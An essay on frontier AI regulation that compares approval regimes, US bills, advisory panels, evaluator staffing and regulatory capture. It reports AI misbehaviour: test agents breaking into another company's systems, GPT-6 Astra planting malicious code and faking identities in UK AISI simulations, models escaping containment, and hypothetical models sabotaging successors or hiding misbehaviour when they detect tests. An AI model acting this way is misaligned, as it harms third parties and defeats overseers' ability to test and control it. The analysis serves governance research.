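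A regulator could withdraw an AI model much faster than a drug. In 2019 a large trial failed to show that the drug Makena prevented premature birth. FDA staff proposed withdrawing it in October 2020, but the company fought the proposal, and the approval lasted until April 2023. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off within hours. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) recounts how a US export control directive in June 2026 effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. But shutting off C5 would not undo its work. If C5 had already written part of C6's training code, the regulator would have to decide whether C6's approval should lapse too.

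### No agreed endpoint for alignment

Every drug trial measures a specific outcome, such as whether patients survive for five years, and Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug regulators also usually know where to look for danger. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and doctors have established ways to measure liver damage and estimate its likelihood. AI could cause harms that nobody has listed, let alone assigned probabilities to. Red teamers attack a model to find its faults, but they tend to try what people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests of US finance before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

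When an outcome is hard to measure, drug researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that they expect to predict the outcome, but that expectation can be badly wrong. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often come before sudden death. The FDA had approved two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, on evidence that they suppressed the heartbeats. In a later trial that followed patients for an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

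Today's alignment tests are all surrogates in this sense. Catching 97% of planted sabotage is useful only if it predicts what the model will do when it has a real opportunity to cause harm, and no one has run the equivalent of the trial that counted deaths.

Defenders of approval regulation can reply that the FDA did not begin with good endpoints either. Carpenter and Ezell describe how its standards developed along with pharmacology and trial methods, and credit cancer researchers with much of the idea of testing in phases. They present approval regulation's poor fit with AI as a current condition that policy could change. A law that made approval depend on good alignment tests would give developers a reason to invent them.

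The weakness of this reply is that the FDA could make mistakes and learn from them. By the 3/*n* rule, a side effect that appears in none of 3,000 trial patients may still affect one in 1,000 people. The FDA accepts this risk because a rare side effect usually harms a few patients at a time, so doctors can report it and the agency can act before it harms many more. A badly misaligned model might do most of its damage the first time it fails seriously. Smaller failures may well come earlier, as the Hugging Face attack did, and a regulator could learn a great deal from them, but it would still have to settle more questions before approval than the FDA does.

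### Dangers during development, and licences for reactors

A drug that fails its trials harms nobody once it is shelved, but an unapproved model can still be stolen. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator should also approve large training runs, some later modifications, or the operation of the data centre. Lawfare similarly notes that lawmakers could require a licence at any of three stages of development, namely acquiring hardware, training and deployment. Testing a model can also endanger outsiders. Phase 1 drug trials expose a few dozen consenting volunteers, but the agents that OpenAI was testing in July broke into another company's systems.

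Nuclear law deals with this better than drug law because the traditional US process requires one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to operate it, so the regulator examines the design before there is any fuel on the site. Reactor operators in many countries must also submit safety cases, which Belfield takes as a precedent for AI training runs. Mark and Scher (2025) also treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent in *Governing AI R&D*. Amodei has written that if the most powerful systems come to resemble weaponizable nuclear materials, they may need stricter rules than aircraft do.

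With two gates, a company may spend billions on a plant and then learn that it can't run it. Utilities disliked that risk, and since 1989 they have also been able to apply for a combined licence before they start building. AI developers would probably ask for something similar. A regulator should be reluctant to agree, because a reactor's properties follow fairly predictably from its design, whereas developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

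The regulator also has to know that a training run is happening. Belfield relied on the amount of computing power that frontier training needed, and acknowledged that large improvements in algorithms would make his proposals "much less motivating." According to Kaplan, such improvements have dominated recent progress at the frontier. A regulator could instead require a few named companies to report every run they expect to advance the frontier, but it would need access to their records to check those reports. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on both development and deployment.

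### Models that change, and copies that nobody can recall

An approved drug keeps the same molecule, but developers keep training AI models after release, connect them to new tools, and embed them in software that lets them act for longer on their own. Carpenter and Ezell point out that each of these changes can change the risk, which makes it hard to say when an old model has become a new one. The changes also make evidence harder to combine, because an incident involving one version may tell us little about another. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that a single model is a poor unit to regulate, since the systems people use combine several models with other software.

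In aviation, the FAA certifies an aircraft's design and must also approve changes to it, with more scrutiny for larger changes. This gives manufacturers a strong incentive to present a change as minor, as Boeing did with its MCAS flight-control software. If a dangerous fault appears later, the FAA can order every operator to fix it.

The FDA has another solution for medical devices, some of which contain AI that their makers regularly update. Since 2022, US law has let it approve a plan for future changes along with the device, and the maker needs no new approval for changes within the plan. Calder could similarly get permission to retrain C5 on new data if it repeated certain tests each time and the scores stayed above an agreed level. Such a plan works for changes that Calder intends to make, but it offers less protection if a customer discovers that C5 becomes far more capable when 1,000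 copies work together.

Copying is the hardest problem for any kind of approval. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. If a developer publishes the weights or a thief takes them, only people who obey the law will comply with an order to withdraw the model. Others can remove the safeguards and pass it on. Comparisons with drugs, aircraft or reactors don't help much here, so a regulator would have to set a higher standard before it allowed a developer to publish weights, and test the model after modifying it as an attacker would.

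In the United States, a veto on release might also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Mark and Scher consider restrictions on releasing open models, or on selling access to a model, to be a form of prior restraint, which is a requirement to get official permission before publishing. In 1965, the Supreme Court ruled that a state board seeking to ban a film had to go to court promptly and prove its case. If judges treated models like films, the burden of proof would move from the developer to the government, and an AI regulator would lack much of the FDA's strength. It is far from certain that judges would do so, and Mark and Scher think free speech law probably doesn't protect model weights.

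### The mandatory designs of 2026

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed a regulator modelled on the FAA. Qualified third parties would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

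The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would regulate developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Independent evaluators would review each developer's latest risk report. An agency could then step in if, for example, an evaluator had too little time or access, or the developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe from models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could bar the agency from acting on its own risk assessment and require it to seek any penalty in court.

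This is weaker than drug approval, because a developer would not generally need permission before releasing a model. One suggested penalty comes close to a gate on scaling, since the agency could bar a developer from deploying more models until the developer had corrected the problem with its existing ones. But the developer could still train its next model in the meantime.

In a memo for Third Way, a centrist think tank, Sexton proposes a system closer to the FDA's. Developers would have to submit a frontier model for review before release, and a model that failed could not go on sale. Either CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, or licensed IVOs would decide. Sexton worries that CAISI could be slow and open to pressure from the White House. IVOs might be harder for politicians to influence but could become rubber stamps for the developers that pay them. He wants every decision to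 block or release a model to be time-limited and as reversible as possible.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make the largest developers hire IVOs, and the government's main tool would be an emergency order. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model, even during development. Sexton objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide whether to block a model before it reaches the public.

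Anthropic then circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. The bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court that a model was dangerous, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026).

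By December, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe it in *The strongest AI bills yet* as a full licensing regime for advanced models. The table compares these designs. It uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors have since revised.

| Design | Trigger | Judge | Consequence of failure | If nobody decides |
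|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June framework | A developer passes the size thresholds | An evaluator, then an agency and possibly a court | Fines, limits on use, or a ban on deploying further models | The model stays in use |
| Sexton's memo | A developer wants to release a frontier model | CAISI or a licensed IVO | No release | No release |
| FRONTIER Act | An IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce | An emergency order to suspend or restrict the model | The model stays in use |
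| Anthropic's leaked draft | The Commerce Department believes a model poses an imminent risk | A federal court | A court order blocking release or use | The model stays in use |
| MONITOR Act | A developer wants to release an advanced model | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | No release | No release |

The last column shows who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the evidence about C5 is as thin as Anthropic's was in October, when METR guessed that the risk was low but did not think the company had shown it. Under the MONITOR Act, Calder could not release C5 until it produced better evidence. Under the leaked draft it could release C5 at once, because weak evidence of safety is not proof of danger. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer and the public but, as Nathan Calvin points out in Hashim's article, not the harm of failing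 to block one. Anthropic reasonably fears arbitrary government power, given what happened to Fable 5, and after the criticism it promised to revise parts of the draft. But that fear does not explain why the draft would let evaluators certify their own qualifications.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the FDA in its adequacy standard. IVOs would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, weighing each by its likelihood and size. The FDA compares a drug's benefits and risks in a similar way, but the same patient usually receives both. Taken literally, the bill's test could allow very dangerous models. If an IVO expected a model to bring $500 billion in benefits, a 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster would count as an expected loss of $100 billion, and the model would pass. An IVO would have a reason to be more careful, because it could lose its licence if a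 model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had warned the developer and proposed an adequate fix.

The bill would also miss the models that California's SB 53 misses, because it defined a frontier model by the same threshold, 10^26 operations. It let officials raise the threshold but not lower it. Anthropic's June framework set the threshold at 10^25 operations and suggested moving to one based on capabilities.

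Some designs give outsiders even less power. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's June blueprint could not block deployment. The record in US states also suggests that a strict law will be hard to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows state bills through June 2026, finds that the most demanding bills failed to gain support, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law. The summer's incidents came later, and the bills before Congress in December are considerably stronger.

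However, even the strongest veto may apply at the wrong stage to control scaling. The MONITOR Act requires approval before release, so it would not by itself stop Calder from using C5 to build C6. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could apply to development, and an August blueprint from the advocacy group ARI would let the government ask a court to halt development or internal deployment. In both cases, Calder would carry on until officials learned of the danger and acted on it.

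## What happens when officials overrule their expert advisers

A regulator with a veto still has to judge evidence that its own staff may not fully understand. For hard decisions, the FDA can consult an advisory committee, whose members it appoints. They are outside scientists and doctors, usually joined by a few representatives of patients, consumers and industry. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang et al., 2024) distinguishes permanent members, who generally serve for several years, from temporary ones, who join a particular meeting because they know the subject. The committee hears from the company and the FDA's reviewers, almost always in public, and usually votes, but the vote does not bind the agency.

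The FDA also decides whether to hold a meeting and what to ask. Suppose an AI regulator convened a panel on Calder's plan to have C4 help train C5. If the regulator asked whether Calder's software had caught 95% of the sabotage its staff planted, the panel would have to say yes, even if most members suspected that C4 could recognise the planted cases. If it asked whether C4 was safe enough to help train C5, members could raise that suspicion. But they would also have to decide how much risk is tolerable, and an official could reply that scientists should not make that decision.

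### How often the FDA departs from a vote

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) compared committee votes from 2008 to 2015 with what the FDA then did. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the study covered 376 meetings, and the agency departed from the committee's advice 22% of the time. In three-quarters of those disagreements, the FDA was stricter than the committee, for example by turning down a drug the committee had supported.

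Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined advisory committee votes from 2010 to 2021 and found that by November 2022 the FDA had acted in line with 262 of 298 (88%). In 20 of its 25 disagreements with committees over new drugs, the FDA approved a drug that the committee had voted against.

The results differ mainly because the teams tracked the FDA's decisions for different lengths of time. Zhang's team looked at what the FDA did within a year of each vote. One year after the votes that Daval's team studied, the FDA had disagreed with its committees 30 times about new drugs and was stricter in 22 of those cases, close to the proportion Zhang's team found. It later approved most of the drugs it had held back after a favourable vote, and more of those the committees had opposed. Among drugs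 that eventually won approval, the median wait was 74 days after a "yes" vote and 700 days after a "no."

Many of the late approvals may have followed new evidence, so they may not all have been overrides. But the FDA seldom asked its advisers to look at that evidence. It held a second committee vote on only eight drugs, six of which had lost the first vote. All six won the second. Companies that return to a committee probably have a better case than before, but the result suggests that panels can change their minds.

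The 88% figure is weak evidence of how much influence the committees have. Daval and colleagues point out that advisers might persuade the FDA, predict what it was going to do anyway, or sit on a committee it had organised to favour its preferred decision. The agency can also avoid an awkward vote by not holding one. It held 50 of these committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021.

### Eteplirsen

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy make almost no dystrophin, a protein that muscles need, and usually die between their teens and their thirties. Eteplirsen, a drug from the company Sarepta, prompts the muscles of about 13% of patients to make a shortened form of the protein. In its main trial, the 12 patients' dystrophin was still only about 0.9% of the normal level after 180 weeks. In a second study, the drug raised dystrophin by about 0.3% of the normal level.

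In April 2016 an FDA committee narrowly concluded that Sarepta had not shown that its drug, eteplirsen, produced enough dystrophin to be likely to help patients. The FDA's review team also opposed approval. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, overruled them, and the FDA approved the drug that September.

Woodcock used accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease because of its effect on a surrogate endpoint, if that effect is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit and the company later runs a trial to confirm it. The reviewers applied the same legal test but thought such a small increase in dystrophin failed it. Woodcock considered their threshold unreasonable. Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval After Eteplirsen* reports that she also argued for flexibility because the disease kills children, had no treatment and affects few people, and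 because the drug had been relatively safe. Those are good reasons to accept weaker evidence, but they don't affect whether 0.3% more dystrophin helps anyone.

Ellis Unger, the official who supervised the reviewers, appealed to the head of the FDA. Borio, the agency's acting chief scientist, chaired the board that considered his appeal and wrote up its conclusions (Borio, 2016, *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*). The board's job was to check whether Unger had received a fair hearing and whether the drug centre had considered all the evidence. It found that both were true, so Borio did not recommend sending the case back. But she noted that a statistically significant increase can be too small to imply any benefit, and the board urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to review the science himself or ask a panel of experts to do it. Califf deferred to Woodcock, according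 to RAPS. An AI regulator could easily set up the same kind of appeal, in which a dissenting evaluator gets a fair hearing but nobody re-examines the disputed judgement.

The FDA had also been less flexible with a competitor. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* notes that the FDA had rejected an earlier drug for the same disease after three randomised trials with 290 patients, because the benefit was unclear. In 2018 the European Medicines Agency refused to approve eteplirsen. The FDA had required Sarepta to finish a confirmatory trial by 2021, but it was still running when the deadline passed. So patients took the drug for at least five years without anyone finding out whether Woodcock or her reviewers had been right.

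### Aducanumab

Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an early analysis predicted that they would fail. When the company analysed more data, one trial suggested that a high dose slightly slowed patients' decline, while the other still found no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee whether the better trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven members voted no and one was uncertain.

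The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021. It granted accelerated approval because it judged that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help, not because it had concluded that the drug slowed decline. An FDA official had told the committee that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate, so the members never voted on the basis for the approval. Three of them resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later worked on the study by Daval and colleagues.

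Later evidence supported the FDA's theory more than it supported aducanumab. In 2022 a large trial found that lecanemab, which also removes amyloid, modestly slowed patients' decline. Nobody confirmed that aducanumab did the same. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, would pay for aducanumab only in clinical trials, and few patients took it. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end its confirmatory trial, saying it wanted to concentrate on other treatments.

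The committee's vote probably had some effect even though the FDA did not follow it, because doctors, hospitals and insurers could read it and decide for themselves about the drug. Nobody has a similar choice when a developer uses a model internally. If an official overruled a panel and let C4 write the training code for C5, the work would start inside Calder and no outsider would have another chance to refuse. An override would therefore matter more for scaling than for drugs.

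### Replacing the advisers

An official can also replace a panel's members. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the government on who should receive which vaccines. Kennedy said the committee had persistent conflicts of interest, and he chose the new members himself. The dismissed members had terms of up to four years, which did not prevent their removal.

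Replacing a panel can be worse than overruling it. When an official overrules a panel, the public can see that the experts disagreed, but a new panel may endorse a decision that the old one would have opposed. In December 2025, the advisers Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had appointed to replace the CDC's previous vaccine panel voted to stop recommending that every newborn get a hepatitis B vaccine.

Medical groups sued, and in March 2026 a federal court blocked the changes to the committee and the vaccine schedule (Techdirt, 2026, *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS*). The government appealed, and in October its lawyer argued that the committee could not meet because the judge might block any new appointees too (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). One appeals judge said he could not tell what authority the order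 was based on (Law360, *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*). The United States therefore had no working vaccine committee 16 months after the dismissals.

Kennedy's case is extreme because of his long opposition to vaccines, but other administrations have also replaced their advisers. The Environmental Protection Agency dismissed the members of its two main science panels under Joe Biden in 2021 and again under Donald Trump in 2025.

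### When an override is reasonable

Officials have good reasons to want the last word. A panel might estimate that C4 has a 2% chance of sabotaging its successor, but the panelists cannot determine from their expertise whether that risk is worth taking to get new medicines sooner or to stay ahead of another country's developers. An official also has to apply the law, which may set a lower or higher standard than the experts would choose.

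Experts may also have their own interests. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or hope to, and others have campaigned for a pause. BioWorld reported that Zhang's team found no significant link between FDA committee members' conflicts of interest and disagreement between a committee and the agency. This is only mildly reassuring, because a conflict could bias both in the same direction.

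The case against overrides is that officials consult experts because they can't judge the evidence well enough alone, and they also hear from people who want a particular answer. BioPharma Dive reports that Unger complained that Woodcock had met patient groups many times early in the eteplirsen review, and that senior staff thought her involvement was "chilling" scientific debate. Patients deserve a hearing, and an AI regulator would have to listen to developers and their customers, but people who want a product now are likely to press officials harder than people it might harm later.

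An override is easiest to defend when the official accepts the panel's findings but disagrees about what to do. An official could say that the risk is 2% and that Calder may go ahead because the benefits are worth it. Legislators and voters could then argue about that choice. Replacing the panel's 2% with a more convenient 0.1% is much harder to justify. Woodcock did some of both when she disputed her reviewers' threshold and argued that the patients' situation justified more flexibility. The FDA avoided its committee's finding on aducanumab by approving the drug on a basis the committee had not considered.

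### Making a panel on scaling hard to ignore

Publishing the votes is the simplest protection, but the FDA's committees already vote in public, and this did not stop either approval. Requiring officials to explain their decisions can constrain them more if a court can review the explanation. US clean-air law requires the EPA to give reasons when it departs from its scientific advisers' recommendations. In 2006 the agency kept its yearly limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre, although the advisers had recommended 13 to 14. A federal appeals court sent the limit back to the EPA in 2009 because the agency had not explained it adequately, and in 2012 the EPA lowered it to 12.

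Six years would be far too slow for frontier AI. An official who overrules a panel on scaling should therefore have to publish reasons before training starts, including whether the disagreement is about the facts or about how much risk to accept. If the developer has new evidence, the same panel should see it.

Fixed terms help only if the law also limits the grounds for dismissal. Terms should also end at different times, so that one official can't replace everyone at once. A binding veto would be the strongest option, since nobody could ignore the panel. But the panel would then be the regulator, and its part-time experts would have to decide how much risk the public should bear. Politicians would also have a much stronger reason to fight over appointments. As a compromise, a "no" vote could stop the training run until a named senior official overrides it in writing.

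The closest existing equivalent is the European Union's scientific panel of 60 independent experts under its AI Act. The panel's strongest power, described in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), is to send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The AI Office enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The table compares the panel's position under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) with the American record.

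| Protection | US experience | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to choose its own questions | The FDA writes its committees' questions | Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the rules provide pay only for work that the AI Office requests |
| Published votes | FDA committees normally vote in public | The panel's opinions are public except for confidential material, but the rules do not require it to publish votes |
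| Written reasons | The EPA must explain why it departs from its clean-air advisers' recommendations | The AI Office must give reasons for refusing a request for information, but the rules do not require any for closing an alert |
| Secure terms | Terms of up to four years did not protect the vaccine advisers | Terms last two years and are renewable, and the rules list grounds for dismissal, such as a loss of independence |
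| Binding veto | None of these committees has one | None |

The EU panel's freedom to raise an alert is an advantage over the FDA's committees, which cannot vote on a drug unless the agency asks them. Its members are also better protected against sudden dismissal than the vaccine advisers were. But all 60 experts started in June 2026, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, could replace most of them when their terms end in 2028.

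The panel includes Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which now has evaluators inside OpenAI. The rules exclude anyone whose job or contract with a developer could affect their independence, and members' declarations of interests are public. Still, the shortage of qualified evaluators is likely to affect official panels too.

At least 31 of the panel's 60 members have to support an alert. The AI Office can ask for more information, and once the alert is complete, it has two weeks to decide whether to act. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the Commission "may" respond by using its powers to investigate. Article 93 lets the Commission, but not the panel, ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

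The panel's work so far has been more modest. After a special meeting in October about models escaping human control, it contributed to the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked the companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment and what they had changed as a result. At least 20 panel members must authorise any request for further documents from a developer for one of the panel's tasks, and the AI Office can still refuse it.

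## Government expertise, staffing and regulatory capture

Members of the EU's scientific panel can keep their other jobs, but an agency that had to judge every frontier model would need full-time experts. Most of the people it would want work for the companies it would be judging. Researchers learn how large training runs go wrong mainly by working on them, and only a few companies can afford such runs. Those companies don't publish everything they learn, because their rivals would read it. Khan concludes that a credible government evaluator has to hire people who have worked at frontier developers, since their expertise barely exists anywhere else.

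A government can also borrow experts for a year or two, or pay outside firms for particular jobs. Even then, it often can't get the details of how a developer trained its model.

### Budgets, staff and pay

The table compares the US, British and EU bodies that test or supervise frontier models. CAISI recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but its older name is still more familiar.

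| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan | £66 million (about $88 million) | Part of the European Commission's budget; in 2025 it offered about €9 million for outside testing |
| Staff | Small, with no permanent director | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 people in 2025, including lawyers and economists |
| Ordinary top salary | About $195,000 | £145,000 (about $195,000), excluding senior leaders | Set by EU pay scales |
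| Sources of staff | Direct hires; it can also borrow from other agencies | AI companies, universities and intelligence agencies | EU officials and specialists on fixed-term contracts |
| Models tested | Unclear, because it has stopped publishing its reports | More than 30 | Able to order evaluations since August 2026 |

The CAISI loan comes from a government technology fund, according to the think tank IFP. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration has asked of it, but the administration requested $27 million for 2027. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on this work as Britain does, CAISI would have $850 million. Understaffing could also weaken legal safeguards. Under OpenAI's June blueprint, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline for evaluating it, and CAISI would be most likely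 to miss deadlines when it was busiest.

The top ordinary salaries at the two bodies are almost the same, and both are far below what AI companies offer, so pay does not explain why Britain has built the stronger one. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many UK AISI employees gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars for what some call a "tour of duty." In return, AISI can offer them early access to unreleased models, long-term funding and priority use of more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. DSIT, its parent department, says AISI had access agreements with the major frontier developers by March 2026.

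CAISI has had much less to offer. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Until such a bill passes, an administration can reshape or close the centre. Researchers willing to take a huge pay cut to work there will probably want more stability.

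### UK AISI's attack on a simulated company

UK AISI's latest cyber test shows what public evaluators can do with enough money and access. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. UK AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing and building one called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that produces valuable research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find.

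In November UK AISI tried the range on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

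UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so the public versions would behave differently. The network had no human defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. However, the models did original security research that UK AISI had not seen in its ranges before, and the institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" (Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)).

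A certifier needs this kind of evidence. OpenAI had rated both models "Critical" for cyber capability, and UK AISI, a public body with no stake in OpenAI's sales, reached the same conclusion from its own test. A disagreement would have tested the institute's influence more, because it has no power to stop a release. The UK's AI minister said the institute's staff had not expected any model to solve Zero Energy until 2027. The test took five months of work to produce, and the newest models beat it on first use, so the institute will need a harder one to tell their successors apart.

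### Why alignment is harder to test this way

Twelve runs are plenty to establish that a model can do something. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times in a row, which rules out a true success rate below about 78% on this network, by the calculation used earlier for clean tests. But if UK AISI gave a model 12 opportunities for sabotage and it took none, that would rule out only sabotage rates above about 22%, which is almost no reassurance.

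Deception also matters more in tests of alignment than in tests of capability. A model that suspects a test can easily pretend to behave well, whereas in a capability test it can deliberately fail but can't fake breaking into a network that is too hard for it.

Government evaluators can still catch bad behaviour. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations of open-source software projects. In 29.2% of them, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that others rely on (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). It also invented fake identities. A certifier could reasonably refuse a model on such a result alone.

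A certifier would need more than the absence of such results to approve a model. It would want to know how the developer trained the model, what the developer's own monitors had caught, and whether the model's internal activity suggested that it recognised when it was being tested. The New York Times reports that UK AISI's researchers don't receive information about how the top models are trained. The institute describes having "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, so it may see more in some cases, but only what the companies agree to share. Without a right to this evidence, a government certifier would have much stronger grounds for refusing a model than for approving one.

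### How capture happens

George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often want regulation because governments can do things for them that they can't do alone, such as keeping out competitors. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railways.

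Stigler thought companies won regulatory favours because they were few enough to organise and each had a lot at stake. The public lost more in total, but each person lost too little to fight it or even notice. Frontier AI has a similar imbalance. A delay could cost any of about five developers billions of dollars, while a lenient approval might slightly raise everyone's chance of being harmed in a disaster.

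Capture can also develop without lobbying. Suppose a new agency has to decide whether Calder, the imaginary developer from earlier examples, monitors its models well enough. The agency's staff have never run a monitoring system, so they ask Calder's engineers what is feasible and design the test around the answer. Khan sees this danger in OpenAI's blueprint, which would have CAISI develop its methods with developers and use measurements they supply. Even if CAISI wrote the final text, the companies would have shaped what counts as dangerous.

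The agency's best evaluator earns $195,000, and Calder could pay her several times that. She may never consciously favour Calder, but the prospect of a job there gives her a reason to avoid a reputation for being unreasonable. She also needs early access to Calder's next model. If the law doesn't guarantee it, a harsh report could mean she gets the model later, or with fewer people to answer her questions.

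Research on other agencies suggests that the prospect of a private-sector job can affect officials' decisions, though not always in the same direction. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents, and lower-quality ones, to firms that later hired them. Patent examiners are a close comparison because they, like AI certifiers, approve or reject companies' applications. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, and found that those who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher. Lawyers can impress future employers by winning difficult cases, and AI evaluators might do so by finding faults that others missed, especially if the agency publishes their work.

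### What would count as evidence of capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter, who also co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, and David Moss argue that a critic alleging capture should first say what the public interest requires, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. The critic also needs evidence that the industry intended this change and did enough to have plausibly caused it. People often apply a lower standard, alleging capture whenever a regulator does something an industry likes.

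CAISI's recent history would not pass that test. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes officials being told to report informally to the White House, and some critics fearing that the centre will mute its findings to please the technology industry. Its silence plausibly harms the public, but no evidence has emerged that developers caused it, and OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Political control is a better explanation on the current evidence, and it would need different remedies.

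Critics also accuse developers of seeking regulation to burden their rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulation can have this effect because compliance has fixed costs, which large companies can bear more easily. Khan compares mandatory audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier. The effect depends on where lawmakers set the threshold and who pays. Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers with very large AI revenues or research budgets, so most start-ups would be exempt.

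A rule can also burden smaller companies and still be justified. If a start-up builds a model that can break into hardened networks, the public needs someone to test it, however small the company is. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the critic would have to show that the rule gives the public too little in return.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* also describes the opposite and less discussed danger of "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens the rules that bind it. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have made the government prove imminent danger in court before blocking a model. This looks more like corrosive capture than like an attempt to hold back start-ups, because it would have protected the whole industry, including Anthropic's rivals.

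### Paying for expertise without becoming dependent

The simplest remedy is better pay. Congress already lets bank regulators and the Securities and Exchange Commission pay more than the ordinary federal scale, and IFP points to special hiring powers that could let CAISI do so for senior researchers. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre instead. The government already pays contractors to run such centres, including the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and the centres can set salaries more freely than a government department can.

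No plausible exemption would let an agency match what the developers pay, though. Fifty researchers at $2 million each would cost $100 million a year, more than IFP's entire estimate for a fully equipped CAISI. An agency can still recruit people who want to serve for a while or who have already made their money.

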